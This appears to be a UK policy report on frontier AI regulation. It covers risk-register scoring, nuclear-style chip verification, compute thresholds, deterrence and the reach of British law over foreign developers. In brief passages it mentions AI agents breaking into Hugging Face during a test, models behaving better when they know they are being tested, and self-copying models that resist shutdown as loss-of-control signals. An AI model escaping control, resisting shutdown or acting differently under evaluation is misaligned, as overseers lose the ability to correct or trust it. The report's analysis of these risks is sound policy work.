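A 0.1% chance of this over two years scores 1 for likelihood, the lowest on the register. A 3% chance scores 3, only one step below a pandemic, which the government puts at 5–25% with the same top score for impact. Reasonable experts could easily disagree over whether the chance is closer to 0.1% or 3%, and the evidence on cyber-attacks doesn't settle it.

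The rules on timing can also change the score, because officials assess an attack over two years and an accident over five. If an attack had a 0.09% chance each year of causing the same damage, its chance over two years would be about 0.18%, which scores 1. If the agent had the same yearly chance of causing that damage by running out of control, without anyone intending it, the chance over five years would be about 0.45%, which scores 2. The accident would rank above the attack even though both were equally likely each year and equally harmful.

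A bigger problem is that the top impact band has no ceiling. An event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everybody in Britain, about 69 million people, would both score 5. Compare the grid attack at 3% with extinction at 0.1%:

- The grid attack causes an average of 0.03 × 2,000 = 60 deaths.
- Extinction causes an average of 0.001 × 69,000,000 = 69,000 deaths.

Extinction would be more than 1,000 times worse on this measure, but the register would place it two columns lower. The register has the same problem with nuclear war. It can help a minister decide how many generators to buy for hospitals, but it can't help them decide whether the worst AI risks deserve the same priority as the worst nuclear risks.

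Officials have good reason to design the register this way, because they use it to plan for emergencies and no hospital or local council can plan for extinction. Multiplying a guessed probability by the UK's 69 million people would also let any sufficiently terrible story outweigh every other priority. It would be better to add bands above 1,000 deaths, say at 100,000 and 10 million, and publish a range of probabilities for each AI scenario with the reasons for it. Ministers would still have to use their judgement, but MPs could see what ministers were assuming.

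### Evidence that would change the estimate

On cyber-attacks, the most informative next test would be AISI's hardest range with experienced defenders watching it. If models still took over the range in most runs, the main reason for discounting the December result would be gone. An open-weight model that matched the December result would also raise the risk estimate. The estimate should fall if defenders use the same models to fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them, which would lead to fewer successful attacks even as models improved. The DWP investigation should also help, because an agent planning and running the attack would be far more worrying than a hacker using a chatbot to write some code.

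On biological weapons, researchers could repeat the Active Site trial with models from late 2026 and include people with some laboratory training. A large difference between the groups would be alarming. If the trial were big enough to detect a doubling of success rates, another null result would be a good reason to lower the experts' 1.5% estimate.

The estimate for loss of control should rise sharply if a model copied itself outside its developer's systems and kept running for days after people had tried to stop it. It should also rise if companies' rate of progress doubled while the amount of human research behind it fell. An increase in code written by AI would not be enough, as Google DeepMind's October figures suggest. Evidence for lowering the estimate would have to address the gap that AISI's directors identified. A developer could predict that a particular safety technique would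 work on a much more capable model, and let AISI check the prediction without the model being able to tell it was being tested. Several such successes would be the best reason yet to think that people can keep control.

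## Does nuclear regulation offer a workable model for AI?

Controls that work on nuclear weapons could fail on AI even if the two are equally dangerous. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. AI developers similarly need advanced chips to train a frontier model. But a finished model is a set of computer files, and someone with a copy needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it.

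In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of those lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. Scholars borrow ideas about deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or point out that governments once seriously discussed handing nuclear weapons to an international body, which makes ambitious proposals for AI seem less far-fetched. Copying a specific nuclear rule, however, would require the technologies to be much more alike.

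### How alike the technologies are

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for nuclear-style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Supports control of training, but much less of use |
| Copying | Every weapon needs its own material | Anyone with the files can copy a model | Makes late control very hard and early control more urgent |
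| Visibility | Large plants, and tests that shake the ground | Large data centres, but invisible computations | Weakens the comparison |
| Civilian value | Few peaceful uses for weapons-grade material | The same chips and models serve ordinary businesses | Makes strict limits expensive |
| Ownership | States ran the early programmes | Mostly private companies | Weakens the treaty model, but suits licensing |
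| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation discourages use | Threats may restrain governments, but cannot prevent accidents | Strengthens the case for prevention |
| Source of danger | Mainly use | Training and testing as well as use | Strengthens the case for control before release |

The civilian value of AI is probably the most expensive obstacle to regulating it like nuclear technology. A government can restrict weapons-grade uranium without hurting many businesses. But the same chip could train a dangerous model or help design a drug, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) makes a related objection, describing nuclear energy as a "well-defined set of techniques" that uses specific, unevenly distributed materials, which is hardly true of AI.

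Private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle to British regulation than to an international treaty. *Silicon Sovereigns* argues that bodies like the United Nations are often ill-suited to having private companies participate directly. But a national licence can bind a company, as British nuclear site licences already do.

Several differences between AI and nuclear weapons make controlling AI more urgent. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen AI model can be copied, and the thief can run as many copies as he has computers for. A warhead in storage also does nothing, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that extra nuclear weapons are of little strategic use to a state that can already retaliate after a surprise attack. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, so governments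 have less reason to settle for the AI they have.

They also point out that the world had seen Hiroshima before governments negotiated over the bomb. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and officials may have to decide on controls without one.

### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing:

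- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, if it makes up at least 20% of the uranium;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 if it makes up less than 20%.

Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up less than half a litre. Uranium fuel for a typical power station is only about 4% uranium-235, so a significant quantity, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, weighs 75 ÷ 0.04 = 1,875 kg. A bomb-maker would then have to enrich it much further, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making weapons-usable uranium.

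The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore need to check stores of plutonium metal much more often than stores of low-enriched uranium.

The operator of each site declares the nuclear material it holds. Inspectors compare the records with what they count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. They look for both single large removals and small thefts that add up over time.

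Small thefts are harder to detect. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1%. The error could be as large as 8 kg, so the accounts alone could not reliably reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

Experts also dispute the thresholds. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal by NRDC, an American environmental group, to cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold to 1 kg. But the dispute is about how little material a skilled designer needs for a weapon, and that amount changes slowly because the physics of a chain reaction does not change.

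A bigger failure emerged after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they checked its declared material. In 1993 the agency began a programme to look for undeclared activities too, which led to an agreement giving inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors of AI would face the same problem with undeclared chips.

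### How inspectors might check AI

AI developers need data, algorithms and chips, and only the chips are physical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its proposals around chips. Other scholars whom Hatz reviews also focus on chips, but point out that they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

Inspectors would start with a register of advanced chips. Manufacturers would record who bought each one, and owners would report when they moved or sold it. Modern chips can already help with this. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that a chip can prove to an outsider that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates.

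*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats checking a chip's location as a separate task. One method is to time the chip's reply to a signal. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted computer in London within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 km away. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and using another machine to answer.

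Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chip itself with external checks, such as network traffic monitors and power sensors, and with whistleblower programmes. Anyone breaking an agreement would have to evade all of these.

Another of its checks is to repeat part of the work. The operator records each training run in short segments, and inspectors rerun a random sample of them on a computer they trust. If a company has falsified 5% of the segments and inspectors rerun 60, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This works only on computations the company has recorded, so inspectors need another way to find the rest.

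Under a reporting rule for large training runs, a developer would declare each run above a set size, with the number of chips and the dates, and inspectors would compare its declarations with what the data centre could have done. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations per second each, could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the company had declared only 1.6 × 10^25, inspectors would ask about the other 10^25, much as nuclear inspectors would ask about missing plutonium. If the chips had been idle, the power records should show it.

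Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can process secret information without revealing it. They were fairly hopeful even though they assumed that developers could spread a training run across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because armies will not want foreign inspectors to examine their weapons.

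### Why a fixed compute limit loses force

Unlike a limit on uranium, any fixed compute limit, including ControlAI's licensing threshold, would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3).

The newest estimate suggests a slightly slower fall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier measurements in October 2026 and arrived at a central figure of about 2.5 times a year, with a wide range:

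| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Tadepalli, central figure | 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| Tadepalli, slow end of range | 1.5 times | 11 years |
| Tadepalli, fast end of range | 7.5 times | 2.3 years |

Half the weight in the central figure comes from the falling cost of running models, but a limit on training depends on the compute needed to train them. In one of the other measurements, which covers training for language models, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That implies a hundredfold fall in about 4.7 years, but the data end in 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which includes improvements made after the main training run, gives a fall by a factor of about 3.5 a year, or a hundredfold in 3.7 years. Five years is a reasonable working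 figure for a hundredfold fall, though three or eight would not be surprising.

Suppose a law restricts training runs above 10^25 operations. Five years later, a developer could get the capability that once required 10^25 operations with only 10^23. A hundred H100s would have needed just over three years for the original run, but could finish the new one in less than 12 days. The regulator would have to lower the limit a hundredfold to keep up.

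If uranium worked the same way, the 25 kg threshold would have to fall to 250 g. No known bomb design could sustain an explosive chain reaction with so little.

Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of the "transformer" design behind today's language models. A regulator who lowered the limit by the same factor every year would be too strict in most years and much too lenient after a breakthrough. The paper also found far smaller gains at very small scales, so people with little compute may benefit less than the averages suggest.

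A fixed limit can still give governments time to prepare. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^27 operations to train, a limit of 10^25 should keep smaller developers from training an equivalent model for about five years. Governments could use those years to fix vulnerable software or make it harder to order dangerous DNA. But this works only if none of the large developers gives its model away.

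### What downloadable models do to control

AISI found that open-weight models hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This is more worrying for regulators than the fall in training costs, because a criminal does not have to wait five years until he can afford to train a model if a large company publishes one in six months.

Running a published model takes much less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers would be enough to run it. Training it might have taken tens of thousands of chips. A register limited to frontier-scale data centres would therefore miss people running the model on two servers, and extending it to every pair of servers would make it enormous.

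After an AI model's files are released, a regulator could order websites to remove them and cloud companies to stop running them. This would inconvenience careless users but do little to stop someone who had already saved a copy. Nuclear regulators don't face the same problem, because someone with a published bomb design still needs to obtain fissile material such as plutonium.

Open-weight models also have benefits. Researchers can study them without a company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records elsewhere. A ban on all of them would be hard to justify on the evidence so far. It would make more sense to require developers to test a model for the most dangerous skills before publishing its weights and, if it has them, to keep it on their own servers while defenders prepare. Britain would need other countries to adopt the same rule, since British users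 can download models from anywhere.

### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed to give them up. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the first formal American plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the plan with a lasting influence on nuclear safeguards. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

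One problem was that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, both secret. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal both at the start, and the United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information.

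The other problem was inspection. To reassure the Americans that there was no secret bomb programme, inspectors would have needed to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, which Stalin regarded as a threat in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly, which ended in 1949, to last for years.

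A chip register could easily repeat the first mistake. If American and Chinese developers had to list all their chips before their governments had agreed on any limits, the side with fewer chips would reveal its weakness and get nothing in return. The two sides could instead report a few data centres at a time, on the same day, and each could stop if the other did.

AI might be easier to inspect than uranium. An inspector in 1946 had to see a plant to know what was in it. A sealed computer program could in principle check whether a training run had exceeded the limit and report only yes or no, without revealing the model. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre for this purpose. Such a check would help only if each side believed that the other had not tampered with the hardware, and in 1946 the two sides could not agree on much simpler things.

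### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rival states could deter one another from building superintelligence, even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They expect a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyber-attack or, as a last resort, by bombing a data centre. If every state expected its project to be sabotaged, none would make the attempt.

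The comparison between nuclear deterrence and sabotaging a rival's AI project is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas sabotage would have to happen before the rival had finished, based on what spies believed about its AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the strategy assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined the point at which a state should attack, and doubts that sabotage would delay a rival for long. If efficiency keeps improving, the rival could also move to smaller sites that are harder to find.

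*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, so it is better to make that temptation predictable. This may be right about the temptation, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, and deterrence would not stop a developer from accidentally losing control of a model.

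Others draw different lessons from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making a country resilient enough that a rival's lead in AI would not be decisive, so that nobody needs to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance. Both approaches seem safer than threats of sabotage, but restraint would need some of the same verification as a treaty, because a government is unlikely to hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same.

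*Superintelligence Strategy* is more persuasive on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists than on deterrence. It proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and cites export controls on chemical and biological materials as precedents. These measures would be useful even if its theory of deterrence is wrong.

### Chemical weapons, biological weapons, aviation and medicines

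The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 accommodates civilian uses better than nuclear law does. Thousands of companies use chemicals that could also help to make a weapon, so the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and requires inspections of private factories that handle the riskiest ones. The challenge inspections in Alex Sobel's bill are modelled on those in the convention, although no member state requested one under the convention in its first 25 years. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. But the convention offers little guidance on copying, because AI models can be copied and sent over the internet and chemical weapons cannot.

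Biological weapons are the closest match to AI in how easily they can be copied. A pathogen reproduces, a small laboratory can grow one, and nobody can recall it once it has spread. The law on biological weapons is also the weakest. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectorate since it came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. This suggests that a ban on something easy to copy needs a way to check compliance, but it does not prove that checking is impossible. AI at least has large data centres to inspect, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like any other.

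Aviation is the best model for learning from accidents. Regulators approve each design before it carries passengers and can ground every aircraft of one type, and airlines and manufacturers report faults. Several works in Hatz's review recommend similar incident reporting for AI. The Boeing 737 MAX is a caution, because the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash, but they could not do the same with an AI model that people had already downloaded.

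Medicines regulation is the model that copes best with products nobody fully understands. Doctors have used some drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work, because trials showed that the benefits outweighed the harm. A company tests a new drug on a few people, then on many, and continues to report side effects after it goes on sale. A frontier model could go through similar stages, first with a few trusted users and then with the public. But AISI's work suggests that a model, unlike a drug, might behave better because it is being tested. Trials also assume that a failure will harm a limited number of people, and those who fear loss of control reject that assumption.

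For most frontier models, staged approval and compulsory incident reporting therefore look more useful than rules designed for nuclear weapons. Nuclear safeguards are the better guide for the largest training runs, where regulators can still count the chips. Hatz's review also covers work on nuclear liability, which could apply to AI developers even if counting chips proved unworkable.

### What a successful verification trial would show

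Most of the AI verification methods are still proposals. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial of some of them on two servers with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they are running. A team that the institute controls will try to cheat, using a plan that Lucid has not seen, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

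Lucid makes verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the system's success, but the design is sensible and the company is frank about its limits. Lucid says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot detect undeclared chips. It also cites a progress report by Amodo, which found that work on securing the computers that would repeat training segments was behind schedule and that nobody had begun attacking that method to find its weaknesses.

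One of the trial's targets is to estimate compute from power use with an error of no more than 10%. Meeting it would be good progress, but a 10% error is too large for a big site. With 10,000 chips, 10% of a month's capacity is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so a company that could hide work within the error would have enough for a 10^25-operation training run in about four months. With 100,000 chips, it would need 12 days. Small thefts from a plutonium plant pose a similar problem, and a convincing trial would have to show that other checks could catch the hidden work.

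The trial would need a clear test of success, like the IAEA's, which sets a quantity and a time limit. For instance, the attackers might try to hide a run of 10^25 operations in a working data centre with thousands of chips, and the inspectors would have to find it within two weeks in at least nine out of ten attempts. The inspectors would also have to avoid false alarms. If they checked 500 data centres every month and wrongly accused 1% of them each time, they would make 60 false accusations a year, and governments would soon stop taking the accusations seriously.

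A second team should act as dishonest inspectors and try to steal the model or the customers' data, since no company or government will admit inspectors who could steal either. Some of the chips should come from Chinese manufacturers, and engineers from countries that distrust one another should examine the monitoring equipment before and after the trial.

For the hardest test, the organisers could hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse, leave them off the register, and ask inspectors to find them from sales records, electricity use and tips from staff. Iraq kept its weapons programme secret from inspectors who were checking the material it had declared, and a developer with an unregistered data centre would try to do the same.

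## How far can British law reach developers based abroad?

Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, so a British frontier law would have force only over what those companies keep in Britain or want from it. For example, a British inspector could enter a data centre in Slough but not one in Tennessee. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, are fairly pessimistic about this, writing that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

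### What Britain has to bargain with

Britain's strongest leverage over foreign developers is probably the researchers they employ in the country. Google DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, still has its headquarters in London. OpenAI opened its first foreign office there in 2023, and Anthropic has one too. British law binds everyone who works in these offices, and a company would struggle to replace hundreds of specialists quickly. But a company that disliked British rules could move its researchers abroad, whereas a nuclear operator can't move its reactor.

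Britain has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. No reliable current figure exists, because companies disclose little about their data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the AI clusters it had identified, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Britain therefore probably had a few per cent at most. Its most powerful public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. When Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis. Stopping every large training run in British data centres would therefore have little effect on frontier development.

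Companies also want British customers, including the government. Ministers signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025. The government could refuse to buy a model that AISI had not tested, probably without a new Act. British public bodies spend around £400 billion a year on goods and services, but only a small part of that goes on frontier AI. Officials who come to depend on a product will also find it harder to threaten its supplier.

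AISI's expertise also gives Britain influence, because developers can learn from its tests. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects a law on frontier AI to be harder to enforce because of geopolitics and because developers know their own systems better than regulators do. AISI narrows this gap in knowledge as long as companies keep giving it access to their models. Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold its latest model, which suggests that companies may not continue to give that access.

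### Three models under section 38

Section 38 of ControlAI's draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill limits offences to activities in the UK, meaning those where "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. Work done wholly abroad is not an offence, but people abroad count as acting in the UK if they direct, control, materially influence or cause activities there.

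British law can easily reach a laboratory that trains a model in London, because the work takes place in the UK. If an American parent company approved the budget and set the technical goals, it could be liable too. Renting chips in Iowa for the training run would probably not put the laboratory beyond the law's reach, because its researchers would still have designed and managed the work in London.

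The second case is a model trained in the United States with help from London researchers. If the "activity" is the whole project, and 30 of its 1,000 staff are in London, their share may not be substantial. But section 7 also makes it a crime to facilitate the development of superintelligence. A prosecutor could therefore base a charge only on the work done in London, all of which took place in Britain, such as devising a method of training a model to hack more persistently. The managers in San Francisco who commissioned that work would then have directed activities in the UK.

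On this reading the bill applies widely abroad, but it would be hard to enforce there. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and American law does not prohibit developing superintelligence, so the managers would be safe if they stayed away from Britain. A court could take a company's fine from its British assets, but American courts do not normally collect other countries' criminal fines. A company's obvious response would be to give the sensitive work to a team elsewhere.

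In the third case, a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model and somebody in Leeds downloads it. The Chinese company commits no offence because it has done nothing in the UK. The person in Leeds can also run the model without committing an offence, unless it is already a superintelligence, because the bill does not ban running a model that merely has dangerous skills. The user could commit a crime by training it further to make it better at hacking. The Home Secretary could give the user an emergency direction to stop running it, but someone would first have to know that the user had it.

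Section 34 of ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to plan for a superintelligence built in another country and to rehearse the plans every six months. The plans would cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. This seems prudent, but if supporters are right about the danger of superintelligence, it is hard to see what the army could do about it.

### Rules that apply to sale or use in Britain

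Parliament could instead regulate any model that people in Britain use, wherever the developer trained it. The Online Safety Act already covers foreign websites that have a significant number of British users or target Britain. It also covers some foreign sites that people in Britain can use if the sites pose a material risk of significant harm to them. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, even if they are based elsewhere.

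A rule covering any model offered to British customers would treat a model developed in London and one developed in America alike. It could also cover a Chinese model whose files had been published, if Parliament decided that publishing them counted as supplying them, but it could not control copies that people had saved.

The bigger gap concerns unreleased models, like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. A company could use its best model only to design the next one, which is the activity that worries AISI's directors most. A rule on sales would not cover this, because the company would not be selling the model to anyone, and section 38 would not cover it if the work were done wholly in California.

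Enforcement against foreign firms has had mixed results:

- Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.
- Ofcom also investigated file-sharing services that criminals could use to spread images of child abuse. Some installed software to detect the images, and others blocked British users.
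- In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Within days X announced restrictions on the tool. Several other governments were also threatening action, so Ofcom can't take all the credit.
- The data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million in May 2022. The two sides were still arguing about whether British law applied when a tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025.

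A company with British customers and a reputation to protect is much more likely to comply than one without either. This is encouraging for a law on frontier AI, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are more like X than 4chan in both respects. But Clearview's case lasted more than three years, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models.

The EU has a larger market than the UK and can impose larger fines, but it does not yet have a long record of regulating frontier models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine them until a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply, but Meta refused. The Commission has done more to enforce its law on online platforms. It fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025, and *The US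 will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is now enforcing the law against ChatGPT.

### The objection that acting alone would be costly and useless

Critics of a British law can argue that it would drive away investment and delay useful models while leaving the global risk much as it was. A rough calculation supports the part about delay. Take a company that expects £2 billion a year from a new model, or about £167 million a month, with sales spread between countries in proportion to their economic output. Britain produces about 3.4% of the world's output. A month's delay to the launch would cost the company:

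- about £6 million if it delayed only in Britain;
- about £50 million if it delayed in Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, which together produce about 30% of world output;
- £167 million if it delayed everywhere.

If the company needed an extra month to satisfy a British regulator, it would have a strong reason to launch on time elsewhere and a month later in Britain. British businesses would lose a month's use of the model, while criminals abroad could still use it against British hospitals.

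The American government has also punished or threatened countries over their technology rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A month later Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI and other technologies, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment in Britain. The United States suspended the deal in December. Newspapers reported that American officials were frustrated with Britain's digital services tax, its food standards and its online safety rules.

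Britain has already backed down once in a dispute with a foreign technology company. Early in 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British customers. The American government took Apple's side, and that August its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

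This pressure helps explain why Labour never produced its AI bill. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), says the government has concentrated instead on winning American investment and aligning Britain's business environment more closely with America's.

However, none of these disputes was about testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. American officials objected to taxes on their companies, to what they considered censorship, and to weaker encryption for Americans. They might object less to a British rule requiring safety evidence that the companies had already prepared for Washington, but they would surely object to one that let a British official block an American product worldwide.

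### Why a British law might have effects abroad

Supporters of legislation have three replies. The simplest is that a good deal of AI development happens in Britain. If Google DeepMind's London staff were working on a dangerous training method, British law could protect an employee who reported it and require the staff to stop. Alex Sobel presents this as a question of sovereignty, and ControlAI cites his article "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch".

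A British law might also give Britain more credibility in negotiations, as the Climate Change Act may have done. ControlAI describes a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". That credibility would help more with undecided countries than with the United States and China, which have much more to give up than Britain does.

The reply with the best evidence is that companies and other countries may copy British rules. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, call this a "London Effect", after the better-known tendency of companies to follow EU rules everywhere. There are some real examples:

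- Britain's code on children's data, which online services had to follow from September 2021, requires high privacy settings for children by default. Around that time Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all changed how their services treated teenagers, well beyond Britain. California passed a law modelled on the code in 2022, although a court blocked it the following year.
- The Modern Slavery Act 2015 made large companies report on forced labour in their supply chains. Australia passed a similar law in 2018.

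A country of Britain's size can also get a foreign developer to change an AI product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training. Italy's economy is smaller than Britain's, though OpenAI may have feared that other EU countries would issue similar orders.

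These precedents suggest that companies will apply a rule widely when following it everywhere is cheaper than running two versions. Safety tests fit this pattern. If AISI shows a developer how to get nerve agent instructions out of its model, fixing the fault only for British users would make little sense. Incident reports fit it too, since a report written for Britain can be sent to anyone. Waiting periods fit it much less well, because a company can observe one in Britain and ignore it everywhere else. A British law that required evidence would therefore have more effect abroad than one that imposed delays.

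Caputo and colleagues would also let the law apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. That could cover an American company with an unreleased model that might attack British hospitals. They would limit this power by having Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, and act directly only in an emergency. They propose free tests and safety certificates for open-weight developers, who may have nothing in Britain to lose. A Chinese developer might accept if British businesses preferred certified models.

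The harmful-effects clause would give Britain a legal claim over models otherwise outside its jurisdiction, but a regulator would still need a way to enforce that claim. The regulator could also rely on a foreign regulator's assurances only if that regulator explained what it had checked, and the American government has so far been secretive.

### What Washington did in 2026

British ministers have no specific power to make a developer withdraw a model. The American government did this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request. A June executive order asked companies to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed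 any licensing requirement, but an October article on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

Britain's position looks weak compared with that of the United States. Anthropic reportedly released Fable 5 and Mythos despite AISI's findings. When the US Commerce Department objected to two of the company's models, they were unavailable for nearly three weeks.

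Even if Britain passed no AI law for fear of losing access to American models, the United States could still cut it off. Export controls let the United States keep technology from foreigners, so a future administration could allow Americans to use a model and deny it to British banks and hospitals.

The interventions weaken the argument that any government that stops a release will lose its AI industry. Anthropic stayed in the United States, but it had few other places to go, and the American government controls exports of the chips it would have needed. Britain could not count on developers staying after a similar intervention.

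They also give Britain a practical aim, to influence American decisions before a model comes out. AISI could share its test results with American officials, who can act on them. This would probably do more for safety than a British veto over British sales, but a government with different priorities would make the final decision. The Information reported in November that American officials would not explain how their testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without knowing the American criteria, a British minister can't tell whether an approved model is safe enough for Britain.

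### The chances of a G20 agreement

EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out that the Manchester Compact, Burnham's plan for common rules on human control and safety checks, is still only a British proposal. The G20 normally works by consensus and cannot compel its members to do anything. Stan notes that its language can still matter, because governments cite it when they regulate at home.

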